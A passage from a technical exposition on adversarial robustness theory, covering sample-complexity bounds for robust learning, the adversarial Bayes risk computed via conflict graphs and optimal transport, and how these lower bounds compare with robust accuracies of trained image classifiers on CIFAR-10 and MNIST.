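**Many subsets make many errors.** Half of all subsets, $2^{m-1}$ of them, omit example $i$. These are the voters in the vote that failed on $i$, so at least half of them, $2^{m-2}$, are wrong at $z_i$. Adding up over the $q$ failures gives at least

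$$q \cdot 2^{m-2} = \frac q4 \cdot 2^m$$

pairs of a subset and a witness that it gets wrong. The average subset is therefore wrong at a quarter of the witnesses or more. Let $g$ be the share of subsets that are wrong at $q/5$ witnesses or more. Those subsets make at most $q$ errors each and the others fewer than $q/5$, so

$$\frac q4 \leq g\,q + (1-g)\,\frac q5,$$

which gives $g \geq 1/16$.

**Few error patterns are possible.** Record for each subset at which of the $q$ witnesses it is wrong. The witnesses are $q$ fixed points and all the $h_J$ belong to $H$, so the VC dimension limits the number of patterns. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, there are at most $(eq/d)^d$ of them when $q \geq d \geq 1$. At least $2^m/16$ subsets have a pattern with $q/5$ errors or more, so at least one such pattern comes from

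$$\frac{2^m}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

subsets or more.

**Few subsets produce any given pattern with many errors.** RERM makes no robust error on its own training examples when the sample is robustly realizable. So if $J$ contained example $i$, $h_J$ would label all of $U(x_i)$ correctly, including $z_i$. An error at $z_i$ therefore means that $J$ omits example $i$. If a pattern has at least $q/5$ errors, all subsets that produce it omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, so there are at most $2^{m-q/5}$ such subsets.

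Comparing the two counts gives

$$2^{q/5} \leq 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only as a power of $q$, so $q$ cannot be large. At $q = 60d$ the left side is $4096^d$, while the right side is 16 times about $163^d$, or roughly 2,610 for $d = 1$. The inequality already fails there, and it fails for all larger $q$ as well. Hence $q \leq 60d$. (If $d = 0$ the class has only one member, and $q = 0$.)

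Since every example in a random sample is equally likely to be the one left out, the expected robust risk of the vote on $m-1$ examples is at most $60d/m$. With $d = 10$ and $m = 60{,}000$, this bound is 0.01. To get a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$, Hanneke and Shaeiri form a vote on each of many prefixes of the data and take the majority of those votes.

The proof uses the perturbation set only as a source of witnesses. It needs one point per failure, so it works whether $U(x)$ has two points or infinitely many. The last step uses the assumption of a zero baseline, which ensures that RERM makes no robust errors on its training examples.

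### Where the baseline loss enters the bound

Without realizability, RERM on a subset may be wrong on examples in that subset, but it makes no more of these errors than the best member of $H$ for the full sample makes there. Hanneke and Shaeiri add to the leave-one-out bound that member's robust errors, which per example approach at most the baseline loss as the sample grows. They also replace the fixed majority threshold with one chosen from the data. The learner uses roughly the first two thirds of the data to compute the share of voters for label 1, and the last third to choose how large that share must be before it outputs 1.

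Write $B$ for the baseline loss, $\inf_{h \in H} R_U(h; D)$. For every distribution $D$, every perturbation set and every $m \geq 1$, the output $\hat h$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_U(\hat h; D) \leq B + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{B\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on nothing else. Everything after the first $B$ is a bound on the excess loss.

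The VC dimension in this formula is that of $H$ itself, without any adversary, so $U$ affects the right-hand side only through $B$.

For example, let $C = 1$, $d + \log(1/\delta) = 15$, and $m = 15{,}000$, so that the last fraction is 0.001. The excess is then at most 0.001 if the baseline is 0, and at most $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.001} + 0.001 = 0.021$ if the baseline is 0.4. The choice of $C = 1$ is only illustrative; the constants in the proofs are larger, so the sample sizes from this theorem would be too.

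| Baseline loss | Excess at 15,000 examples | Bound on the robust risk | Examples for an excess of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.014 | about 3,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.111 | about 17,900 |
| 0.4 | 0.021 | 0.421 | about 63,000 |

Suppose a stronger adversary raises the baseline from 0 to 0.4. The bound on the robust risk rises by 0.42, of which 0.40 is baseline and 0.02 is excess. If the two labels are equally common, a robust risk of 0.421 is still 0.079 lower than a constant classifier's.

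This learner has a safeguard that the definition does not require. The thresholds it chooses from include one that makes it output 1 everywhere and one that makes it output 0 everywhere, so it also competes with both constant classifiers. An inequality in the proof implies that, if $H$ has at least two members and $m \geq 6$, the learner's robust risk exceeds the trivial loss by at most a term that vanishes as $m$ grows. For halfspaces through the origin and an adversary who can submit any input, the baseline is 1 and any output satisfies the definition, but this learner's robust risk would still be near the trivial loss, though it cannot be lower when no classifier can do better.

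The agnostic bound has less support than the realizable one. Montasser's agnostic result is weaker by logarithmic factors and has no term that shrinks with $B$, so only the September preprint supports the sharper bound. The last step of its proof uses a lemma from another 2026 preprint, by Engelund Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy.

### What "no additional statistical cost" means

Hanneke and Shaeiri summarize their theorem by saying that adversarial robustness has no additional "distribution-free statistical cost". They mean that the number of examples that suffices for every distribution and every perturbation set has the same order as in ordinary PAC learning, in both the realizable and agnostic cases. No learner can improve on these rates for all perturbation sets at once, because one of those sets is $U(x) = \{x\}$, where the lower bounds for ordinary learning apply.

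Sample complexity here measures only the number of examples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the baseline. If a class contains a classifier with zero ordinary risk but none with robust risk below 0.4, sample complexity does not measure that 0.4 loss in accuracy.

The guarantee is also distribution-free, so it bounds the worst case over all distributions. On a particular distribution, robust learning can still need many more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and others on data from two spherical Gaussian clouds in $p$ dimensions, where a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning but robust learning requires at least on the order of $\sqrt p/\log p$. This is compatible with the worst-case bound for halfspaces, which have VC dimension $p+1$, because that bound grows in proportion to $p$, faster than either of those numbers.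 The Gaussian data are far easier than the worst case for an ordinary learner, and requiring robustness removes part of that advantage. The worst-case theorem therefore can't tell someone how many more examples robustness will require on their particular dataset.

For a fixed pair of $H$ and $U$, the number of examples needed can be much smaller than the bound, and it is zero for the whole-space adversary of the previous section. Earlier bounds that were nearly linear in $d$ for general metric perturbations compared the learner with a benchmark that faced a larger perturbation set (tolerant learning), while the 2026 results hold without this relaxation.

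The exact version of binomial bagging trains $2^m$ classifiers. A version with random subsets needs on the order of $d^* + \log(m/\delta)$ RERM calls for each initial segment of the data, and $d^*$ may be exponential in $d$. These calls can run in parallel, unlike those in boosting. Each call must solve the RERM problem exactly, whereas adversarial training of a neural network only approximates a solution. The theorem also does not apply to a single adversarially trained network, because RERM alone can fail. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether combining several such networks in this way would improve their robustness on new data.

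### Realizable and agnostic learnability coincide

The realizable guarantee promises a low loss and the agnostic one only a low excess, so one might expect fewer classes to satisfy one than the other. They are the same classes. Every agnostic learner is automatically a realizable one. For the other direction, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, give a general reduction that turns a realizable learner into an agnostic one. For ordinary classification it has three steps:

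1. Draw some unlabelled inputs and a separate labelled sample.
2. Label the unlabelled inputs in every way that some member of $H$ would, and run the realizable learner on each version.
3. Return whichever output has the fewest errors on the labelled sample.

One of the labellings in step 2 is that of the best classifier in $H$. This classifier fits the data perfectly under that labelling, so with high probability the realizable learner returns a classifier close to it. Step 3 then only has to choose from a finite list.

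The argument needs a change for the robust loss because it assumes that two classifiers that agree on most inputs have nearly the same risk. This is false for robust risk. All members of the signature class agree on every clean input, but their robust risks on one distribution range from 0 to 0.5. Hopkins and colleagues list robust learning among the settings that a modified version of their reduction covers.

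Montasser and colleagues had already proved the equivalence for the robust loss by another route. Let $M$ be the number of examples with which a realizable learner achieves a robust risk of at most 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. Given an arbitrary sample, the agnostic learner first uses RERM to find the largest part of it on which some member of $H$ makes no robust error. It then boosts the realizable learner on that part until a majority vote is robustly correct on all of it. The vote can only be wrong on the discarded examples, and the best member of $H$ makes at least that many errors on the full sample. Again a small number of examples determines the vote, so the result carries over to new data, and

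$$O\left(\frac{M}{\varepsilon^2}\log^2\frac{M}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

examples suffice. If $M$ is finite, so is this number.

Assuming realizability therefore does not change which classes are learnable under a given $U$. It improves the rate from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ and sometimes makes the computation easier. For ordinary halfspaces, finding a nearly optimal member of the class is NP-hard in the agnostic setting but easy in the realizable one. The rate changes gradually as the baseline loss increases. In the table, reaching an excess loss of 0.01 takes 1,500 examples at a baseline of 0, about 3,900 at 0.01, and 63,000 at 0.4.

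If a modeller assumes realizability and the true baseline is 0.4, the class is still learnable, but the learner achieves a robust risk close to 0.4.

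## How the perturbation set raises the baseline loss

Part of the baseline loss, the adversarial Bayes risk, depends only on the data distribution and the perturbation set. It is the lowest robust risk of any classifier. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) point out that the PAC papers, including their own from 2018, do not analyse this risk.

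### Two inputs in conflict

Suppose $x_0$ has label 0, $x_1$ has label 1, and some input $z$ belongs to both $U(x_0)$ and $U(x_1)$. The adversary can submit $z$ in place of either. A classifier that labels $z$ as 0 errs on $x_1$, and one that labels it as 1 errs on $x_0$, so no classifier is robustly correct on both.

Let $D$ produce $x_0$ and $x_1$ with probability 1/2 each. Every classifier then has a robust risk of at least 1/2, so the baseline loss is at least 1/2 for every $H$. A constant classifier has a robust risk of exactly 1/2. The labels contain no noise, and a classifier that labels both points correctly has zero ordinary risk.

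Two inputs can conflict even if the adversary cannot turn either into the other. For example, if the adversary can shift numbers by up to 0.1, then 0.42 and 0.58 conflict because both can become 0.5.

Almost every perturbation set allows such conflicts. Suppose the adversary may leave any input unchanged and can change at least one input $x$ into a different input $x'$. Then $x$ and $x'$ overlap, since both can arrive as $x'$, and some noise-free distribution has a baseline of at least 1/2. Because any overlap has this effect, guaranteeing low robust risk requires an assumption about $D$.

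### Counting conflicts in a sample

Now let $D$ be uniform over $n$ labelled examples. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) defines a conflict graph with a vertex for each example and an edge between two examples with opposite labels whenever their perturbation sets overlap.

A matching is a set of edges that have no endpoints in common. Every edge in a matching forces at least one error, and these errors fall on different examples, so a matching of size $m$ forces at least $m$ errors. The best classifier makes no more errors than the largest matching forces. By König's theorem, if every edge of a graph joins one group of vertices to another, the largest matching has as many edges as the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. The classifier can give up on the examples in that set. The remaining examples have no conflicts with each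 other, so it can assign label 1 to everything the adversary can reach from those with label 1, and label 0 to everything else. Hence

$$\min_h R_U(h; D) = \frac{\text{size of the largest matching}}{n},$$

where $h$ ranges over all classifiers.

For example, take eight numbers and an adversary who can shift each by up to 1. The numbers 2, 4, 10 and 12 have label 1, and 0, 1, 3 and 11 have label 0. There are six conflicts:

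- 2 conflicts with 0, 1 and 3;
- 4 conflicts with 3;
- 10 and 12 both conflict with 11.

The pairs 2–0, 4–3 and 10–11 form a matching of size 3. A matching of size 4 would have to include both 10 and 12, but each conflicts only with 11. The lowest robust loss is therefore 3/8. One classifier that attains it labels everything below 2.5 as 0 and the rest as 1. The adversary can make it err on 2, 3 and 11, but not on the other five points.

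All eight examples are in at least one conflict, yet the best classifier gets five right. Counting conflicts, or the examples in them, can therefore make the problem look harder than it is. The best classifier's loss is 3/8 and the trivial loss is 4/8, so the classifier's edge is 1/8.

With more than two labels, knowing which pairs of examples conflict is not enough to determine the lowest robust loss. If the adversary can turn three equally likely examples with different labels into the same input, the lowest robust loss is 2/3. If it can do this for any two of them but not for all three, a deterministic classifier can still be right on only one example. But a classifier that chooses between the two possible labels with equal probability wherever two perturbation sets overlap has a robust loss of 1/2. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*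 (2023) therefore uses a hypergraph, in which one edge can join three or more examples, and computes the lowest loss with a linear program. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers other loss functions.

### The optimal-transport formula

For continuous distributions, a transport plan replaces the matching. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the distributions of the inputs with label 0 and label 1. A transport plan $\pi$ pairs all the probability in $p_0$ with all the probability in $p_1$. Formally, it is a joint distribution of pairs $(x, x')$ in which $x$ has distribution $p_0$ and $x'$ has distribution $p_1$. Bhagoji and colleagues assign each pair the cost

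$$c_U(x, x') = \mathbf{1}[U(x) \cap U(x') = \emptyset],$$

which is 0 if the two inputs conflict and 1 if they do not. The cost of a plan is the probability that it pairs inputs that do not conflict. The cheapest plan therefore pairs as many conflicting inputs as possible. If $T_U(p_0, p_1)$ is the lowest cost of any plan, the adversarial Bayes risk is

$$R_U^* = \tfrac12\big(1 - T_U(p_0, p_1)\big).$$

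It is easy to see why the risk cannot be lower. Fix a classifier and a plan, and let $a(x)$ be 1 if the classifier is robustly correct on $x$ and 0 otherwise. A classifier can be robustly correct on both members of a pair only if they do not conflict, so

$$a(x) + a(x') \leq 1 + c_U(x, x').$$

Averaging over the plan gives $2(1 - R) \leq 1 + T$, where $R$ is the classifier's robust risk and $T$ is the plan's cost, so $R \geq \tfrac12(1 - T)$. The best classifier and the minimum-cost plan achieve equality by Kantorovich duality, a standard theorem of optimal transport. For finite data, this is essentially König's theorem again. In the example with eight numbers, the plan pairs three quarters of the probability at zero cost, so $T_U = 1/4$ and the lowest robust risk is 3/8.

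If the adversary can move an input by up to a distance $r$, two inputs conflict when they are at most $2r$ apart. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof of the formula for this case, where the cost is 1 for pairs more than $2r$ apart. At $r = 0$, the transport cost is the total variation distance between $p_0$ and $p_1$, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes risk.

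The formula also shows whether a high baseline is due to $H$. In the earlier example with inputs uniform between 0 and 1, a shift of up to 0.1 gave thresholds a baseline of 0.2. A plan can pair each input $x$ between 0.3 and 0.5 with $x + 0.2$. These pairs cover 40% of the probability of each label, so no classifier has a robust risk below 0.2, and a richer class would not lower the baseline.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) extends the formula to labels with unequal frequencies by allowing transport between distributions of unequal total mass. Its minimax theorem also implies that an optimal adversary can commit to one shifted version of $p_0$ and one of $p_1$ before seeing the classifier, and even a classifier designed against those two distributions cannot get below the adversarial Bayes risk.

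### When a best classifier exists

The adversarial Bayes risk is an infimum, so there might be no classifier that attains it. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier does if every $U(x)$ is nonempty and closed and $U$ is upper hemicontinuous. Roughly, upper hemicontinuity means that a tiny change in $x$ cannot give the adversary access to inputs far from $U(x)$. In $\mathbb{R}^d$, closed balls of a fixed radius satisfy these conditions.

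There may be several best classifiers. For closed balls, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) states that if one best classifier assigns label 1 to the set $A_1$ and another assigns it to the set $A_2$, then the classifiers that assign label 1 to $A_1 \cup A_2$ and to $A_1 \cap A_2$ are also best. These results concern the set of all classifiers, but a particular $H$ may contain no best classifier even when its baseline loss equals the adversarial Bayes risk.

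### Two Gaussian clouds

Let the inputs with label 1 have a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and the inputs with label 0 one with mean $+1$, both with standard deviation 0.5. The labels are equally common, and the adversary can shift an input by up to $r$. Consider the threshold at 0, which labels negative numbers 1. The adversary can make it err on an example with label 1 if the input is above $-r$, which has probability

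$$Q\left(\frac{1 - r}{0.5}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. By symmetry, the probability is the same for label 0, so this is the robust risk of the threshold.

Pydi and Jog show that for $r < 1$ no classifier does better than the threshold. Their transport plan shifts one normal curve towards the other by $2r$. The means are then $2 - 2r$ apart, and the two curves overlap in an area of $2Q((1-r)/0.5)$. The plan can pair that much probability between points at most $2r$ apart, so the adversarial Bayes risk is at least half of that area, $Q((1-r)/0.5)$, which equals the threshold's adversarial risk.

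| Radius $r$ | Baseline loss | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.477 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.341 |
| 0.9 | 0.421 | 0.079 |
| 1 or more | 0.5 | 0 |

For $r < 1$, the adversary's best strategy is to shift every input by $r$ towards the other class. The classifier then has to separate two normal distributions with means $-(1-r)$ and $1-r$. At $r = 1$ these distributions coincide, so the classifier can do no better than guessing, even though the adversary can move an input only half the distance between the original means.

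Beyond that radius, the threshold at 0 is worse than guessing. At $r = 1.2$ its robust risk is 0.655, while both constant classifiers have 0.5. Every other finite threshold also has a robust risk above 0.5, but the risk approaches 0.5 as the threshold moves away from 0 in either direction. The class of finite thresholds therefore has a baseline loss of 0.5, which no threshold in the class attains.

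Training may also fail to minimize the robust risk in this case. In practice, training minimizes a surrogate loss, a continuous substitute for the count of errors. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) shows that, for a certain family of surrogates, minimizing the surrogate is guaranteed to minimize the robust risk only if the best classifier is essentially unique. This means that for any two best classifiers, every classifier whose label-1 region lies between their intersection and their union is also best. The condition fails at $r = 1.2$ because both constant classifiers are best, and the threshold at 0 lies between them but is not best.

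With many coordinates, a very small perturbation can have the same effect. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the general problem of two normal distributions with the same covariance. Suppose the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, the means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the adversary can shift every coordinate by up to $r$. The adversarial Bayes risk is then

$$Q\left(\sqrt{\sum_i \max(|\mu_i| - r,\, 0)^2}\right).$$

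Suppose there are 1,000 coordinates, each with $\mu_i = 0.1$. A single coordinate predicts the label with an error of 0.46, but using all of them reduces the ordinary Bayes risk to 0.0008. Adversarial shifts of up to 0.05 per coordinate raise the minimum risk to 0.057. Shifts of up to 0.1, a tenth of each coordinate's standard deviation, raise it to 0.5, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

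If we add one coordinate with $\mu_i = 1$, the floor at $r = 0.1$ is $Q(0.9) = 0.184$, and the best robust classifier uses only the new coordinate. Its ordinary risk is 0.159, compared with 0.0005 for a classifier that uses all 1,001 coordinates, so robustness and ordinary accuracy require different classifiers on these data.

### How fast the baseline rises at small radii

In both Gaussian examples the formula for the distribution is known exactly. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study how much an adversary of small radius $r$ can cost when the distribution satisfies only some general conditions. They measure a classifier's excess risk from the ordinary Bayes risk and split it into two parts:

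$$R_U(h) - R^* = \big(R_U(h) - R_U^*\big) + \big(R_U^* - R^*\big),$$

where $R^*$ is the ordinary Bayes risk. The second part is what they call the irreducible cost of perturbations. It belongs to the baseline, and it remains even if the learner knows the distribution.

The size of this cost depends on the region where the labels are nearly a coin flip. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of label 1 at $x$. The ordinary best classifier changes its label where $\eta$ crosses 1/2. Zhang and colleagues use an exponent $\beta$ for the smoothness of $\eta$ in its least smooth direction, and an exponent $\alpha$ such that $\eta$ is within $t$ of 1/2 with probability at most of order $t^\alpha$. In the worst case over such distributions, the irreducible cost is of order

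$$r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} \quad \text{if } \alpha\beta < 1, \qquad\qquad r \quad \text{if } \alpha\beta > 1.$$

At $\alpha\beta = 1$ the worst-case increase in baseline loss is of order $r$, with an additional logarithmic factor if $\beta > 1$. For $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$ it is of order $r^{3/4}$, so making the radius 16 times smaller reduces this rate only by a factor of 8.

The exponent comes from a tradeoff between two ways to label a stretch of width $w$ on which $\eta$ is above 1/2 in one part and below it in another, by about $w^\beta$. If a classifier uses both labels there, the adversary can make it err on inputs within $r$ of the boundary between them, which adds about $r$ to the loss. If it uses only one label, it is wrong about one of the parts, which adds about $w^{\beta+1}$. Using one label therefore gives a lower loss on stretches narrower than about $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$.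 When $\alpha\beta < 1$, a distribution can contain many such stretches, and together they add more than order $r$ to the loss.

The result is a worst case over a class of distributions whose inputs have positive density throughout the unit cube. When inputs with different labels lie far apart, the irreducible loss can be zero.

### When the adversarial Bayes risk is zero

The adversarial Bayes risk is zero if and only if, apart from a set of examples with total probability zero, no input with label 0 conflicts with an input with label 1. If there are no conflicts, a classifier can assign label 1 to everything the adversary can reach from inputs with label 1, and label 0 to everything else. Conversely, a classifier with zero robust risk is robustly correct on almost every example, and it cannot be robustly correct on two that conflict. (As before, this assumes that $U$ is regular enough for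 a best classifier to exist.)

If an adversary can move inputs by up to $r$, the baseline loss can be zero only if inputs of opposite label are more than $2r$ apart. A distance of $1.5r$ is too small because the adversary can move both inputs to the point halfway between them, even though it cannot turn either input into the other.

Pydi and Jog prove that, when the two labels are equally common, the adversarial Bayes risk reaches its maximum of 1/2 if and only if the inputs of one label can be paired with those of the other so that paired inputs are at most $2r$ apart (again except on a set of probability zero). In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, shifting one label's distribution by 2 gives the other's, so the condition holds for all $r \ge 1$.

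When inputs are about $2r$ apart, a small change in the data can have a large effect on the adversarial Bayes risk. For two equally likely inputs with opposite labels, the risk is 1/2 if they are exactly $2r$ apart and zero if they are slightly farther apart. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example with three labels in which an arbitrarily small shift of one point reduces the adversarial Bayes risk from 2/3 to 1/3. It also shows that distributions close to $D$ can have a much lower adversarial Bayes risk than $D$, but not a much higher one.

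A sample can therefore make the lowest achievable loss look far too low. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, and the adversary cannot change them. The true Bayes risk is 0.5, but no input occurs twice in the sample, so the conflict graph has no edges and the lowest loss on the sample is zero. Kim and Kwon replace the fixed limit on distance with a penalty on the adversary that grows smoothly with distance, which improves the statistical behaviour. If the associated transport problem has a unique solution, the sample value is approximately normally distributed around its mean, with a spread proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, though that mean can still differ from the true value.

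$H$ may contain no robust classifier even when the data have well-separated labels. Let $D$ produce the string 0000000 with label 0 and the string 1111111 with label 1, half the time each, and let the adversary flip one bit. The strings differ in all seven places, so a majority vote of the bits gives the right label even after three flips, and the adversarial Bayes risk is zero. Now let $H$ be the class of parity functions. The parity that outputs the first bit has zero ordinary risk. But every nonconstant parity has robust risk 1 against this adversary, as in the earlier parity example, and the two constants have robust risk 0.5. The baseline loss is therefore 0.5, and all of it is due to $H$.

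## How high the baseline is on image data

On standard image datasets, at the radii researchers usually test, the lowest robust loss computed from the images is zero or close to it. Trained networks do much worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best-documented network has a robust loss of about 0.26. But the computed minimum is probably too low, and some permitted perturbations change what people see in the picture, so learning may not account for the whole gap.

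All the minima in this section allow any classifier, so they estimate the adversarial Bayes risk.

### Distances between differently labelled images

The $\ell_\infty$ distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Images with different labels conflict if they are at most twice the adversary's radius apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of ImageNet's classes.

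| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Radius at which conflicts begin in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The values in the last column are half those in the third. On CIFAR-10, the adversary needs a radius more than three times the usual 8/255 (0.031) to create even one conflict in the training set.

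The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few bad examples. SVHN, for instance, contains one image twice with different labels, and one very noisy image. A classifier that fails only on these three of the 73,257 training examples has a robust loss of just 0.00004 on the training set. *OCCAM* (2024) reports a similar check of 40,000 Tiny ImageNet images, which found only 4 duplicates with different labels.

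Two images can easily be far apart in this norm. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and two images avoid a conflict at radius 8/255 if even one of those numbers differs by more than 16/255. Two photographs of the same dog would usually differ by that much somewhere.

The distances also don't reliably predict how well training will work. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) shows that networks reach different robust accuracies on variants of MNIST with the same distance between classes. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), CIFAR-10 networks had the best overall accuracy when their training radius was less than a fifth of the radius implied by the separation distance.

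### Minimum losses computed from the data

Bhagoji and colleagues used the matching method to compute the minimum loss for two classes. They took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (where the two classes are cats and horses). Against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, the minimum loss was almost always zero at radii below 0.5. At a radius of 0.5, it jumped to 0.5 because the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

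The results were more informative with the $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, in which many small changes add up. CIFAR-10 needed a much larger $\ell_2$ radius than the other two datasets before the best possible classifier was reduced to guessing, so its classes are the best separated. Yet adversarial training stopped converging beyond a radius of only 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST.

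The 2023 extension to many classes, *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, found a larger gap. One experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each of planes, birds and ships, again with an $\ell_2$ adversary. At a radius where the lowest possible loss is near zero, a network trained with TRADES (a common form of adversarial training) could not get its loss much below 0.6. That is only slightly better than a constant classifier, which has a loss of 0.667 on three equally common classes.

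The exact minimum takes too long to compute with all ten classes, so the paper gives lower and upper bounds on the full training sets. The two bounds are nearly equal at the usual radii. Conflicts among three or four images have little effect on the lower bound. CIFAR-10 has 3 million such triples and 10 million such quadruples at radius 3, and including them leaves the bound unchanged. Conflicts are concentrated in a few pairs of classes. The hardest pairs on MNIST at radius 3 are the digits 4 and 9 and the digits 7 and 9, and the hardest pair on CIFAR-10 at radius 4 is birds and deer.

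On CIFAR-10 the minimum is still zero at an $\ell_2$ radius of 2. This agrees with the distances Yang and colleagues measured, because changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of only 1.74.

### Why the computed minima are too low

A minimum computed on a sample is, on average, no higher than the minimum on the population. Let $h^*$ be a best classifier for the distribution $D$, and let $\hat R_U(h; S)$ be the fraction of robust errors that $h$ makes on a sample $S$. The best classifier for the sample does at least as well on it as $h^*$ does, so

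$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\min_h \hat R_U(h; S)\Big] \leq \mathbb{E}_S\big[\hat R_U(h^*; S)\big] = R_U(h^*; D) = R_U^*.$$

The expected minimum loss also cannot fall as the sample grows. Removing each example in turn from a sample of $n+1$ examples gives $n+1$ smaller samples. The best classifier for the full sample has an average loss over the smaller samples equal to its loss on the full one. Each smaller sample's minimum loss is no higher than this classifier's loss on it, so the average of these minimums is no higher than the full sample's minimum.

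The 2023 paper has figures showing the effect. It computes the minimum for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, both on 1,000 training images per digit and on all of them, about 6,000 per digit.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Minimum, 1,000 images per digit | Minimum, all training images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 |
| 2.5 | 0.0193 | 0.0260 |
| 3 | 0.0877 | 0.1098 |
| 3.5 | 0.2283 | 0.2587 |

At radius 2, the larger sample more than doubles the estimate. The table does not show where the figures would settle with more data.

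In the earlier coin-flip example, a sample had no conflicts although the true risk was 0.5. The same can happen when the labels contain no noise. Suppose a population has 10 billion equally likely images in two classes, and each image conflicts with exactly one other. Every classifier then has a robust loss of at least 0.5. A random sample of 60,000 images contains about 1.8 billion pairs, and each pair conflicts with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so the expected number of conflicts is 0.18. With a probability of about 84%, the sample contains no conflicts and its minimum robust loss is zero.

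Real photographs may be nothing like this, but the separation distances cannot rule it out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness on the distribution, but they argue that close images with different labels must be rare, since they found none between the test and training sets. This is good evidence that a robust classifier exists for those images, but much weaker evidence about the population, because such a pair can be found only if both images are in the data.

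The bias does not affect a comparison on the same images. For the planes, birds and ships, the computed minimum is exact for the 3,000 training images, and the network's loss of 0.6 is on those same images. The gap between the two must come from the choice of network or from the training.

### The best robust accuracies so far

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, evaluates networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. They trained the network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. The previous records for robust accuracy were 70.69% and 71.07%, both from 2023.

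The 2024 result still appears to be at or near the top. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists it as number one on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 networks there at this radius, none published after 2024. *MeanSparse* (2024) claims to improve on the leaderboard's best results by suppressing small variations inside trained networks, so the record may be somewhat higher than 73.71%.

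The next table compares this result and the best certified results that the 2023 paper reports with the minima on the training images. Certified losses may be too high because they count every image without a proof of robustness as an error, while losses under attack may be too low.

| Data and adversary | Minimum on training images | Loss of trained network | Trivial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 0 | 0.263 (attack, 2024) | 0.90 |
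| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 (certified, 2023) | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 (certified, 2023) | 0.90 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ 1.52 | 0 | 0.27 (certified, 2023) | 0.89 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ 2.0 | about 0.001 or more | 0.44 (certified, 2023) | 0.89 |

The paper gives the last minimum as 0, but its own figure of 0.0045 for three of the ten digits implies a slightly positive value.

Networks lose most of their advantage over a constant classifier at radii where the training images still have no conflicts. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Conflicts in the training set begin at about 27/255, so at 16/255 the minimum loss on the training images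 is zero, while the network's loss is 0.78. At 32/255 the network's loss is 0.885, barely better than the constant classifier's 0.90.

### How much of the gap is baseline

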